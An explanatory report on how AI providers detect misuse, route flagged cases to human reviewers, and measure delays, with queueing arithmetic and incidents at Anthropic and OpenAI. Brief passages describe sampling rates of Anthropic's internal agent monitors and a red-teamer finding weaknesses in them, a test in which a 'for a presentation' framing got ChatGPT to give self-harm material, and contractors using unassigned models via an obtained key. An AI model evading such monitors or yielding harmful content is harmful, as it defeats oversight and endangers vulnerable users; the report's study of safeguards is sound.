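# How AI Providers Triage Suspected Misuse for Human Review, and How Long It Takes

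## The path from a flag to a decision

Companies that offer AI models to the public scan how people use them for signs of misuse, such as fraud, malware, planned violence and sexual images of children. Software does most of the scanning, and human reviewers check some of what it flags. They can dismiss the suspicion, warn the user, close the account or have the company tell the police. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Police reports are much rarer than bans. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, made just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026).

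In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot on a Monday morning to write text messages that appear to come from a courier company and request a small customs fee. Each message looks like an ordinary delivery notice, so the model writes them. The user then has the model build a payment page and shares it through a public link.

| Time | Event | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The user asks for the first fraudulent message | |
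| Monday 14:00 | A classifier flags the account; software disables the public link and puts a case in the fraud queue | Detection, 5 h |
| Monday 20:00 | A reviewer opens the case | Waiting, 6 h |
| Monday 20:10 | The reviewer passes it to a fraud specialist | Review, 10 min |
| Tuesday 09:10 | The specialist opens it | Waiting, 13 h |
| Tuesday 09:30 | The specialist decides on a ban | Review, 20 min |
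| Tuesday 09:35 | Software closes the account | Action, 5 min |

The alarm at 14:00 was a *flag*, a signal from a classifier, a user report or an investigator that some activity may be misuse. The reviewer opened a *case*, which consists of one or more flags together with the conversation, the account's history and other context. *Triage* is deciding which cases get human review, in what order and by whom. Disabling the link was a *provisional action*, an automatic and reversible step taken before any human decision. Handing the case to the specialist was an *escalation*, which can also mean passing a case to someone outside the company.

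The table shows two durations. *Latency* is the time from the harmful activity to the action that stops or reports it, here 24 hours and 35 minutes. *Turnaround time* covers only the period from when the case enters the queue to the final decision, here 19 and a half hours. A provider can truthfully report its turnaround time while its latency is much longer.

### The stages

The first step is detection, for which OpenAI uses classifiers (models that sort text or images into categories of harm), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. *Our commitment to community safety*, an April 2026 OpenAI post about violence, lists these methods and gives the company's fullest account of its review process. People can also report content.

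The next step is admission, the decision whether a person should review a flag. OpenAI has described this step in two slightly different ways. In the April post, it says trained staff assess flagged accounts or conversations in context. *Transparency & content moderation*, a page OpenAI updated six days later, says its team "may review flagged content". The second description is probably closer to practice, since it allows for software to close a flag without human review.

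The provider then sends the case to people who know the subject, and the order of their queue determines which case they open next. The categories that outside reporters choose are an unreliable basis for routing. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions reports in which reviewers found a different violation from the one the reporter had chosen, and OpenAI acted on the reviewers' category.

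OpenAI's reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They may find a violation, or a sign that the user could carry out an act of violence. They may escalate the case for more detailed review, or dismiss or deprioritise it as low risk. The rules they apply also change, and the current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Some providers add a step before anyone reads the material. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, a reviewer needs a team manager's approval to open it, which protects privacy and adds another person to the process. The reviewer must also use a secured workstation. Microsoft exempts some approved customers from human review altogether.

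Action can be as mild as a warning or a block on sharing one item. When OpenAI bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria. A few of those end in a *referral*, which is a report the provider makes on its own initiative to the police or another authority. OpenAI makes a referral when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

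Appeal is the last stage, and it matters most to users banned by mistake. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. On its help page, Anthropic promises a reply "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline.

The stages do not always run in this order, and sometimes a provider acts before a person reviews the flag. OpenAI described one such process in its report on 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. When a classifier flagged an uploaded image as possible child sexual abuse material, software removed the image temporarily. A human moderator then confirmed or undid the removal, depending on whether the image was illegal. If it was, OpenAI removed it permanently and reported it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports.

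### Where the time goes

Latency is the sum of four parts:

L = D + W + R + A

D is detection time, from the harmful activity to the flag. W is the time the case spends waiting, R is the time people spend reviewing it, and A is the time between the decision and its taking effect. Turnaround time is W + R. In the courier case, D is 5 hours, W is 19 hours across two queues, R is 30 minutes and A is 5 minutes. Review takes up only 2% of the total, so training reviewers to review cases twice as fast would save 15 minutes. If the case had gone straight to a specialist who was free at 14:00, the ban would have taken effect at 14:25, and latency would have been under five and a half hours instead of over 24.

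Now suppose the classifier misses the messages, and the provider learns of them only when a bank traces the payment page and writes in three weeks later. D is now 504 hours. The steps after the flag still take 19 and a half hours, so latency is almost 524 hours. Cutting that turnaround time to zero, which no provider could do, would reduce latency by less than 4%. If the user sent all the messages in the first weekend and then stopped, faster review would prevent no harm. If the fraud is still going on in week four, faster review does help, because each hour saved spares that hour's victims. But spending more on reviewers would not have helped the people defrauded in the three weeks before the case reached a queue.

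Providers have some choice about when to start measuring latency. If someone misuses a model every day for a month, a provider that measures from the last harmful act will report a much shorter latency than one that measures from the first.

OpenAI's April post gives no duration for any of the four parts. One outside test gives a rough idea of how slowly OpenAI can answer a user's report. In September 2025 a campaign group used an account in the name of an Irish 13-year-old to send OpenAI 20 reports about harmful content that ChatGPT had generated. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply within two weeks, which came seven days after the report. The test measured only replies, so OpenAI may have read more of the reports than it answered. The test was also a small sample of one kind of complaint.

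### Blocking, account review and investigation

The courier case is an example of account review, but much of what providers do against misuse is very different. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) distinguishes between enforcement during a conversation, measures against accounts, and the monitoring and investigation of wider patterns.

Real-time blocking happens while the user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic runs several classifiers alongside a conversation, each checking for a particular harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, software can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's words. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply entirely. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (February 2026) describes the same classifiers, along with user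 reports and action against accounts that break the rules. OpenAI is moving further in this direction by automatically ending chats in which someone seems fixated on violence and possibly pausing accounts where that keeps happening. This blocking involves no queue, so W and R are zero, but there is still a risk of a wrong decision that no person has reviewed.

Account review considers what a person did over many messages, and the role of human reviewers in it varies. According to OpenAI, in 2024 the individual violations that could lead to someone losing an account were typically found by manual review, while software counted them and sent warnings. Anthropic's recent ban numbers are hard to reconcile with that process. It reported 11.4 million bans in six months, up from 1.45 million in the previous six. That is about 63,000 a day, which at five minutes each would occupy some 650 people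 for eight hours a day, seven days a week, not counting time spent on flags that did not lead to a ban. Anthropic does not separate the bans that a person decided from the automatic ones, but software very likely accounts for most of them. Some require no judgement about a conversation, since Anthropic also bans people for opening accounts from countries it does not serve.

Investigations of organised actors are slower and start from more places. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and publicly available material as sources of leads. Investigators work out what the actor was doing and how, and identify the actor where the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and sometimes share the findings with governments or the public. Anthropic does not say how long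 any of this takes.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) shows why an investigation may expand well beyond the first flag. Staff were looking into AI-generated social media posts, which led them to a self-described expert community in Israel, a website full of copied and misattributed academic work, and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The company banned a whole cluster of accounts of Russian origin. In a separate inquiry into a criminal scam network, OpenAI also found signs of human trafficking or forced labour. A reviewer who had banned the first suspicious account within the hour could have warned the other operators and might never have learned what the account was part of. A short turnaround time is therefore a poor measure of success for this work, although the actor may still be using the model while the investigation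 continues.

### What carries over from social media, and what does not

Social media companies built most of these detection and review systems before chatbots became popular. Automattic, which owns the blogging site Tumblr, describes using hashing, spam classifiers and machine-learning detection on its *Digital Services Act* page, with a person reading each user report and appeal. AI providers have adopted these methods, and for some of their features they also report under the Digital Services Act, using the same standard templates as social platforms. Anthropic notes in its February overview that the format "is not always suitable for a service like Claude.ai".

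One reason is that most conversations with an AI model are private. Anyone who reads a threatening post on a social network can report it, and so can "trusted flaggers", expert bodies whose notices get priority under EU law. Trusted flaggers send few reports, even to a very large platform. TikTok (2025) counted 82 in a period when it removed about 27.8 million pieces of content. In a chatbot conversation, only the user sees the answer, and a fraudster will not report a helpful one. Detection therefore rests mostly on the provider's software. In its account of how it fights child sexual exploitation, OpenAI states that human expert review "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse".

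So when the classifier misses something, usually no one opens a case. A victim, a bank or an intelligence partner may report the misuse later, as in the three-week version of the courier fraud, but nobody can count on it. Missed cases also don't appear in the statistics. A provider whose classifiers catch only obvious misuse could report a short average turnaround time because the difficult cases never entered the queue.

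Harm also builds up differently in a private conversation than on a social network. A false or violent post does more damage the more people see it, so a moderator can use the view count as a rough guide to urgency, and removing the post early prevents most of its eventual views. A private conversation has one reader however long it stays up, and the harm depends on what that person does next, which the provider usually cannot see. There may be no harm for weeks, and then all of it at once. The provider may also be unable to prevent the harm once the model has answered. Banning the courier fraudster on Tuesday morning stops them from getting new messages written, but they still have Monday's messages on their phone.

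The older logic still holds for the public parts of AI services. OpenAI lets users share conversations by link, publish customised versions of ChatGPT in a store and post to an Explore feed ranked partly by likes. An item there can gain an audience while it waits for review, as a social media post can. Influence campaigns, however, reach their audience on other companies' platforms. OpenAI could ban the accounts behind the Russian "sovereignty" index, but removing the posts was up to the sites that carried them.

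## What gets sent to human review

AI providers handle far more conversations than they could pay people to read. Reviewers see a conversation only if a detection tool or a person flags it and it then meets the provider's rule for entering the review queue. Either step can filter out real misuse.

### Where flags come from

Hash matching is the most reliable tool, and a match leaves a reviewer little to decide. It is also the narrowest, because it can only find images that someone has already catalogued. To find new images, providers use classifiers that estimate from the picture whether it is illegal. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them, about five in six, came from hash matching. Its classifier for new material accounted for 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or imminent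 danger to a child. This doesn't necessarily mean that most such images on Claude are already known, because known images are much easier to find.

Hash matching does little to catch harmful text, because a fraudster can reword a message endlessly. In 2024 OpenAI scanned shared conversations and custom versions of ChatGPT with a specially trained version of its Moderation API, a classifier it also offers to outside developers. Its categories include harassment, self-harm, violence and sexual content involving minors. Another classifier checked entries in the GPT Store for imitations of known brands. OpenAI's investigators also looked for fraud without waiting for software to flag it.

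Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, can take more context into account. The provider gives the model a policy and a conversation, and the model judges whether the conversation breaks the policy. Each judgement costs more than a small classifier's, so a provider may check only part of its traffic this way. Anthropic does this when it uses large Claude models to monitor AI use inside the company. The security blog ai.rud.is gives the rates in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its reading of Anthropic's own report. One monitor checks 25% of the consequential actions that common coding agents take, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools, and 0.02% of the rest.

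A monitor that reads 0.2% of exchanges misses nearly all harmful acts that happen only once, because it has a one in 500 chance of reading any given exchange. Sampling can still reveal repeated behavior. If an agent does the same harmful thing in 500 separate exchanges, the monitor has a 63% chance of reading at least one of them.

People supply the remaining flags. They can report an item with a button in ChatGPT or the GPT Store, or through OpenAI's web form. These reports can cover harms for which the provider has no classifier.

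### The arithmetic of rare misuse

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations a day with a model, and 100 of them involve serious misuse. If a classifier flags 90% of the serious conversations and mistakenly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will produce about 100,000 false alarms a day along with the 90 real cases.

*Recall* is the share of real misuse that the classifier flags, here 90%. *Precision* is the share of flags that are real misuse, here 0.09%, or about one in 1,100. At five minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 8,300 hours a day, or more than a thousand people working eight-hour shifts. Each reviewer would see a real case about once every twelve working days.

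A provider can put a second stage between the classifier and the reviewers, such as a larger model that reads each flagged conversation in full. Suppose this stage passes on 90% of the correct flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | Serious | Harmless | Precision | Recall | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 | | | |
| After the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% | 90% | about 8,300 h |
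| After the second stage | 81 | about 1,000 | 7.5% | 81% | 90 h |

A dozen people can now do the work, and about one in 13 of the cases they review is real. But the second stage discards nine serious conversations a day, and the classifier had already missed ten, so reviewers never see 19. The second stage is still worthwhile for a provider that has only 90 hours of review time a day. If its reviewers picked 1,081 flags at random from the classifier's output, they would find about one real case a day instead of 81.

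The nine lost conversations are hard to find afterwards because they are among some 99,000 discarded flags. Someone reading those flags at random would open about 11,000 before finding one, which would take more than 900 hours, ten times the daily review budget. Testing the system with planted examples, or having someone try to get past it, takes less work. Anthropic's internal monitoring has a second stage that leaves about 50 records of agent activity a week for researchers to read. According to ai.rud.is, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking that monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

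The example also assumes that the second stage can easily dismiss the classifier's false alarms, but both models may mistake a crime novelist's dialogue for a real threat. If the second stage sent 5% of the false flags to reviewers instead of 1%, they would need about 420 hours a day to find the same 81 real cases.

Providers publish little that outsiders could use to replace these invented rates with real ones. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that a new moderation model had done 42% better on an internal test, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. That measure summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all possible cut-off scores, so outsiders can't tell from it how many false flags OpenAI gets at the cut-off it uses.

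Appeals are weak evidence of how accurate bans are. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3% of them. In the next six months it banned nearly eight times as many accounts, and the success rate of appeals rose to about 11%. The number of appeals was about 3.5% of the number of bans in both periods, so a higher rate of appeals does not explain the change. The bans may have become less precise as their number grew, but Anthropic may also have become more lenient on appeal. People with a good case are also probably more likely to appeal than fraudsters who have another account.

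### Combining flags into a case

If a single flag has one chance in 1,100 of being real, a reviewer needs more evidence, which further flags on the same account can provide. Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone engaged in serious misuse, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. A flag is 900 times as likely on one of these accounts as on any other (90% against 0.1%), so each flag multiplies the odds of serious misuse by 900. After one flag the odds are 900 to a million. After a second they are 810,000 to a million, a probability of about 45%.

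This works only if the two flags are independent, and flags on the same account often aren't. A nurse who asks about overdoses may set off the same classifier every day for the same innocent reason, so the tenth flag adds almost no evidence to the first. A classifier's flag and a bank's complaint about the same account are much stronger evidence together, because an innocent explanation for one is unlikely to explain the other.

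Some misuse can be detected only when software examines many requests together. Someone preparing a cyberattack can ask for a network scan one day and a login script another, and each request looks like routine technical work. Anthropic gives this as a reason for moving towards 30-day data retention for its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is. It has also seen attackers take over a customer's account or access key and use the model against that customer's own systems. It caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time.

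Some business customers have arranged for the provider to keep none of their data, so a flag on their activity may come with no history to build a case from. Anthropic's plan would override that arrangement for the models it covers. According to ai.rud.is, some heavily regulated customers are likely to leave as a result.

Grouping flags by account also saves work, since a reviewer can read the account's history once and decide on 20 flags together. The number of cases can therefore be much smaller than the number of flags, and publishing only one figure gives a poor idea of reviewers' workload.

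### Why fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time

Classifiers usually produce a score, and the provider decides what happens at each level. A common method uses two thresholds. Software acts automatically on scores above the upper threshold and takes no action on those below the lower one. Reviewers get everything in between, on the theory that a person helps most where the classification is least certain.

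*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) analyses this method mathematically for social media, where platforms either keep or remove each post. It finds that fixed thresholds can send reviewers the wrong cases, because an average score doesn't show how much the underlying cases differ.

In an invented example, an AI provider has two kinds of flag, with harm and good counted in points per hour. The first kind is insults in role-play. If the provider leaves these conversations alone, half do 0.5 points of harm and half do 0.5 points of good, so the average is zero, on the border between harm and good. The second kind is questions about a laboratory procedure. Nine in ten come from students and do 5 points of good, while one in ten comes from someone dangerous and does 20 points of harm, so the average is 2.5 points of good. A two-threshold rule may well ignore the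 laboratory questions and send the insults to reviewers.

It is better to review the laboratory questions first, even though the software's average score for them is further from the border. Whatever the software does with the insults, it is wrong half the time and loses 0.25 points per hour on average. If it ignores the laboratory questions, it loses 20 points in one case out of ten, an average of 2. Reviewing a laboratory question therefore prevents eight times as much loss as reviewing an insult.

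The other weakness is that the thresholds stay fixed while traffic and staffing change. When traffic is heavy, more cases fall between the thresholds than reviewers can handle, and all of them wait. Reviewers run out of cases when traffic is light, even though they could be catching mistakes the software makes just outside the thresholds.

### An admission rule that depends on the queue

Lykouris and Weng propose an algorithm called BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. *Idiosyncrasy* is their word for the differences between cases that look alike to the software. BACID sends a case to review when the expected loss from leaving it to the AI outweighs the delay it would impose on other cases. The rule is to admit a case if

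β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per hour if software makes its best guess and nobody checks it, as with the 0.25 and 2 points above. The lifetime ℓ is the number of hours a wrong decision would keep doing damage. Q is the number of cases of the same type already waiting, which estimates the delay that one more would cause. The weight β puts the two sides on a common scale. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(K × M), where K is the number of types and M is the longest lifetime of any type.

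With four types and a lifetime of 100 hours for each, β is 1/20. The left side is 10 for a laboratory question, so BACID admits one if no more than ten others are waiting. It is 1.25 for a role-play insult, so BACID admits one only if at most one other is waiting. As the queue grows during a busy evening, a new case needs a higher value to be admitted. When the queue empties, BACID admits cases that it would have left to software a few hours earlier. A separate part of the algorithm chooses which waiting case a free reviewer opens.

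Lykouris and Weng compare the rule with an ideal planner who knows in advance how many cases will arrive and how much reviewing capacity there will be. Reviewers work at the same speed in both cases, but the cases the planner admits for review incur no loss while they wait. A policy's *average regret* is its loss per period minus the planner's.

Two simple policies can do badly in an example where one new case arrives each hour and the only reviewer finishes one every two hours on average. The planner has half the cases reviewed and loses r × ℓ / 2 per hour on the others. A policy that relies on software alone loses r × ℓ per hour, so its regret, the loss beyond the planner's, is r × ℓ / 2. A policy that sends every case to review has a regret of at least r × ℓ / 6, because the queue grows without end and most decisions come after the damage has finished. Both regrets grow in proportion to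 the lifetime ℓ.

For BACID, Lykouris and Weng prove that

average regret ≤ C × (w × √(K × M) + K)

C is a constant, and w is the length of the window within which the planner may use later reviewing capacity for earlier cases. The main term of BACID's bound grows with the square root of how long wrong decisions go on doing damage. If they did damage for 100 times as long, that term would grow only tenfold, while the regret of the simple policies could grow a hundredfold.

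The square root comes from balancing two losses that depend on β. A larger β sends more cases to review, which limits the extra loss from unreviewed cases to at most w/β. It also lengthens the queue, and the loss from waiting grows roughly as β × K × M. Setting β to 1/√(K × M) makes both losses grow with √(K × M). Lykouris and Weng also construct a setting in which every deterministic rule that does not change over time has a regret of at least √M / 6, so no such rule can improve on the square root in general.

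A fixed threshold offers no such guarantee. In the worst case, every new item falls just outside it and the software handles everything without human review. A well-chosen threshold may still work well where traffic and staffing are steady.

The proof assumes that every review reveals exactly how harmful a case is and corrects any mistake. That is a strong assumption for social media and a stronger one for private chatbot conversations, where the harm may depend on what the user does later. If reviewers recognised only half of the dangerous laboratory questions, a review would prevent about 1 point of loss per hour instead of 2, and BACID should stop admitting such questions when more than five are waiting instead of ten. The model also assumes that harm is spread evenly over a case's lifetime, which fits a post that people keep viewing better than a user planning a single attack.

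The basic version of BACID also needs to know r for each type, and providers can learn it only from cases that people have reviewed. In an example from Lykouris and Weng, a platform receives text posts, half of them harmful, and videos, 95% of them harmful. The videos have a much shorter lifetime, and the platform starts with no reviewed examples of them. A version of BACID that uses optimistic estimates of the value of review will, with high probability, never have a video reviewed, because the queue of text posts is always longer. Without data, it estimates the average harm of a video at zero and leaves all the videos up.

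One remedy is to reserve a place in the queue for a case that is mainly useful for training the software, and to give that case priority. AI providers face the same problem with each new kind of misuse, because no reviewer has yet labelled an example of it.

### Two failures at intake

A rule for choosing which flags go to human review has no effect if the flags never reach it. This happened at Anthropic for eleven months, on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers to produce training data. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed the failure in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people held some 133 million exchanges on these platforms from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that are supposed to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors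 had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a relatively unsophisticated attacker.

A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the platforms sent no flags to any reviewer. From inside the company, those eleven months would have looked the same as if nobody had asked about biological weapons.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic used a model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people sent during the period. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose.

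The result is reassuring about the 62 but is weaker evidence about the red-teaming transcripts, most of which staff set aside because of where they came from. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. An attacker in that role would have had a good excuse for asking about weapons. The 30 transcripts chosen at random were harmless, but up to about a tenth of the 378 could still be a problem.

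Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the disclosure, Zvi (2026) agrees that long use is more dangerous but doubts that short use is safe, because someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer. Anthropic also concluded that similar undiscovered gaps were now more likely, and Zvi considers this the right thing to worry about. Such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic before anyone notices.

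A smaller incident on the same platforms shows how much can depend on outsiders. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic warned the company that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models they had not been assigned. They had had access to one of these, Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the delay was in detection.

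User reports may also go unanswered. OpenAI replied to only one of the 20 that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sent from the account of an invented 13-year-old girl. Its researchers had used the account for two conversations with ChatGPT, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. In some prompts they said the material was for a presentation, which made ChatGPT more likely to answer. The next day they reported the 20 most harmful answers separately. OpenAI's one reply did not identify the report it concerned, address the harmful answer or offer a next step.

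CCDH could see only the girl's inbox, so it couldn't tell whether anyone read the 19 reports that got no reply. All 20 reports came from one account on one day and concerned two conversations, so a provider that groups flags by account might have combined them into one case and sent one reply. The complaints were about ChatGPT's own answers, and if OpenAI changed the model or its filters in response, the inbox would not have shown it.

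Together, the reports and the conversations behind them suggested that a 13-year-old might be thinking about suicide. Judging by the inbox, nobody wrote to her about it in two weeks, whether or not a reviewer noticed.

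## Why waiting times grow, and how they are reported

After a case enters the queue, its wait depends mainly on how much spare time the reviewers have. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts that waits grow slowly while reviewers have plenty of spare time and very fast as it runs out. A few percent more cases can therefore leave a previously prompt team hours behind.

### Little's law and the busy reviewer

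The *arrival rate*, λ, is the number of cases that enter the queue per hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the number a reviewer can finish per hour when cases are always waiting. For a single reviewer, *utilisation*, the share of available time the reviewer spends on cases, is λ/μ.

Little's law connects the arrival rate with turnaround time:

N = λ × T

N is the average number of open cases, including any under review, and T is the average turnaround time. If six cases arrive per hour and each stays open for two hours, 12 are open on average. The law holds for any queue that is stable over the long run, whatever order reviewers work in. For example, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals in six months came to about 2,200 a day. About 15,400 would be open at any time if the average appeal took a week, and about 66,000 if it took 30 days.

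Little's law also gives the average turnaround time for one reviewer who takes cases in order of arrival. Suppose that cases arrive independently and at random, and that the time already spent on a review is no guide to how much longer it will take. A new case then finds N open cases on average, each needing another 1/μ hours. It also needs 1/μ hours itself, so

T = (N + 1) / μ

Replacing N with λ × T and solving for T gives

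T = 1 / (μ − λ)

Turnaround time therefore depends on the gap between capacity and arrivals. For a reviewer who can finish ten cases an hour, the formula gives these averages:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Turnaround time | Open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

A review takes six minutes on average in every row. Going from 9.5 to 9.9 arrivals an hour adds 4% more cases but makes turnaround five times as long. The reviewer has three spare minutes an hour to clear the backlog from busy spells at 9.5 arrivals, but only 36 seconds at 9.9. The reviewer can't use a quiet hour to get ahead, because the later cases haven't arrived yet.

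At ten or more arrivals an hour, the queue has no stable average length. With 11 arrivals an hour it grows by 24 cases a day, so after a week a new case joins behind about 168 others and waits nearly 17 hours. A slightly stricter admission rule can help a lot, because keeping 0.4 cases an hour out of the queue can cut turnaround from ten hours to two.

### Teams, long reviews, bursts and nights

A team that shares one queue has much shorter turnaround times than those in the table. Suppose ten reviewers can each finish ten cases an hour, and 95 cases arrive per hour. If each reviewer has a separate queue, average turnaround is two hours. If they share one queue, the average is about 16 minutes, because no reviewer sits idle while a case waits for a colleague. Turnaround still rises steeply near full capacity, reaching just over an hour when 99 cases arrive per hour.

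Much of this advantage disappears when few reviewers have the skills a case needs. If only one reviewer can both read Amharic and judge a question about nerve agents, cases that need both skills wait for that person, no matter how many colleagues are free. In the courier example, the case waited six hours for a general reviewer and then another 13 for a fraud specialist.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. For one reviewer and random arrivals, the average waiting time before review is

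W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − λ/μ))

E[S²] is the average of the squared review time, so a few long reviews have a large effect. At 9.5 arrivals an hour, cases wait 57 minutes on average if every review takes exactly six minutes. If 95% of reviews take two minutes and 5% take 82 minutes, the average review still takes six minutes, but the average wait is about nine hours. A new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, and all the cases queued behind it have to wait for that review to finish.

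Cases don't arrive independently either. A trick for getting around a model's safeguards may spread on a forum, or a new classifier may start flagging a whole category of conversations at once. If 100 extra cases arrive together, a reviewer who can finish ten an hour and normally receives nine will need about 100 hours to clear the backlog, compared with 20 hours for one who normally receives five.

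When nobody reviews cases at night, delays build up even if the team can finish more cases a day than it receives. Suppose five cases arrive every hour, and a team works from 09:00 to 17:00 and can finish 16 an hour. It receives 120 cases a day and can finish 128. But 80 cases are waiting each morning, and the team doesn't catch up until about 16:15. Average turnaround is nearly eight hours, even if the cases arrive at regular intervals.

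### Facebook's simulator

Facebook had all of these complications at once. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes the simulator the company used to test staffing changes before making them. The simulator replays past cases with their recorded review times and follows the hours when reviewers were logged in. Each simulated reviewer takes the highest-priority case they have the skills to handle. A case can move to another queue if no available reviewer speaks the language, or pause and reopen later, as with a video that needs repeated checks.

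In one experiment, reviewers in Texas handled queue A, while reviewers in India and the Philippines handled queues B and C. The simulation tested what would happen if the Texas reviewers also took over queue B, which a company might want because of time zones.

| | Texas reviewer hours | Hours of work | Utilisation | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 1,660 | 1,601 | 96.4% | 189 seconds |
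| Texas also handles queue B | 1,660 | 1,653 | 99.6% | 1,343 seconds |

The extra work added 52 hours, or about 3%, and turnaround became seven times as long. Spare time fell from 59 hours to seven, a factor of about eight. The single-reviewer formula, in which turnaround is inversely proportional to spare capacity, therefore comes close to the simulated increase. It would have been poor at predicting turnaround in seconds, which depends on team size and shift timing.

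Makhijani and colleagues give several reasons for simulating the system instead of relying on formulas. The standard results they considered assume that arrival and service rates stay constant and that capacity keeps up with demand, and neither was true at Facebook. The results also assume that the harm from delay is known when a case arrives and rises smoothly. At Facebook, that harm depended on how many people would see a post, which could change abruptly, and on how severe the violation was, which nobody knew until a reviewer had looked at the post.

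A live trial would have been difficult as well. Facebook's reviewers worked on several queues, so changing one queue would have affected the others that the company might have used for comparison. Hiring people or training them in new skills is also slow and hard to undo.

The simulation still depends on a good measure of reviewers' available time. Facebook used gaps in mouse and keyboard use to estimate when logged-in reviewers were inactive. If it had missed another 50 inactive hours among the Texas reviewers' 1,660 hours, their true utilisation at the start would have been 99.4%, not 96.4%. A provider that makes this mistake can believe it has room for more cases when it has almost none.

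### Medians, slow cases and open cases

Companies often report their speed as a median, the time within which they finished half of the cases. Suppose a provider takes one hour each to finish 60 cases, ten hours each to finish 30 and 30 days each to finish ten. The median is one hour, while the mean is about 76 hours. If the slowest ten had taken a year each, the median would still be one hour.

The slow cases may also be the ones that matter most. A reviewer can dismiss an obvious joke in seconds, but a plausible threat may need a specialist, a translation and a second opinion. Percentiles show these delays more clearly. In the example, the provider finished 90% of cases within ten hours but needed 30 days to reach 95%.

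According to Social Media Today, TikTok's median time to action on reports of illegal hate speech was 3.05 hours in the second half of 2025, and it reviewed 88.7% of content flagged by users within 24 hours. The two figures cover different sets of reports, but the second means that about one flagged item in nine took more than a day.

Medians based on few reports can also change a lot by chance. TikTok said its median response time to trusted flaggers fell by 20 hours in the first half of 2025. That median was based on only 82 reports, so a handful of unusually easy or difficult ones could account for much of the change.

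Leaving out open cases can distort the figures even more. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test of OpenAI, only one of 20 reports received a reply, and it took seven days. The median was therefore seven days for answered reports, but more than two weeks for all 20.

Statisticians call the unanswered reports *censored*, meaning that their final waiting time is unknown but is at least as long as they have waited so far. A provider can include them by calculating, for each day of waiting, the share of reports open at the start of that day that were closed by the end of it. If 40% close on the first day and half of the rest close on the second, 30% are still open after two days. A report that arrived yesterday counts towards the first day's share but not yet towards the second.

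A provider that leaves open cases out of its turnaround statistics also gives its reviewers an incentive to close new cases quickly and never return to old ones, because that keeps the median low. When the backlog is eventually cleared, the old cases enter the statistics and the median gets worse, even though the service is improving. By Little's law, a provider that receives 1,000 cases a day and reports an average turnaround of two hours should have about 83 cases open. If it has 5,000, its average probably leaves many of them out.

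One EU test avoids this problem by measuring against all the notices sent. Companies that sign the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech promise to review at least half of the notices from selected monitoring organisations within 24 hours. The European Commission describes the test as "mystery shopping" that lasts up to six weeks. The target amounts to a median review time of 24 hours or less, and a company can't improve its result by leaving difficult notices unopened. However, the target sets no time limit for the other half. The test also has errors, many of them apparently caused by monitors using the wrong reporting channel.

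### What the Digital Services Act requires

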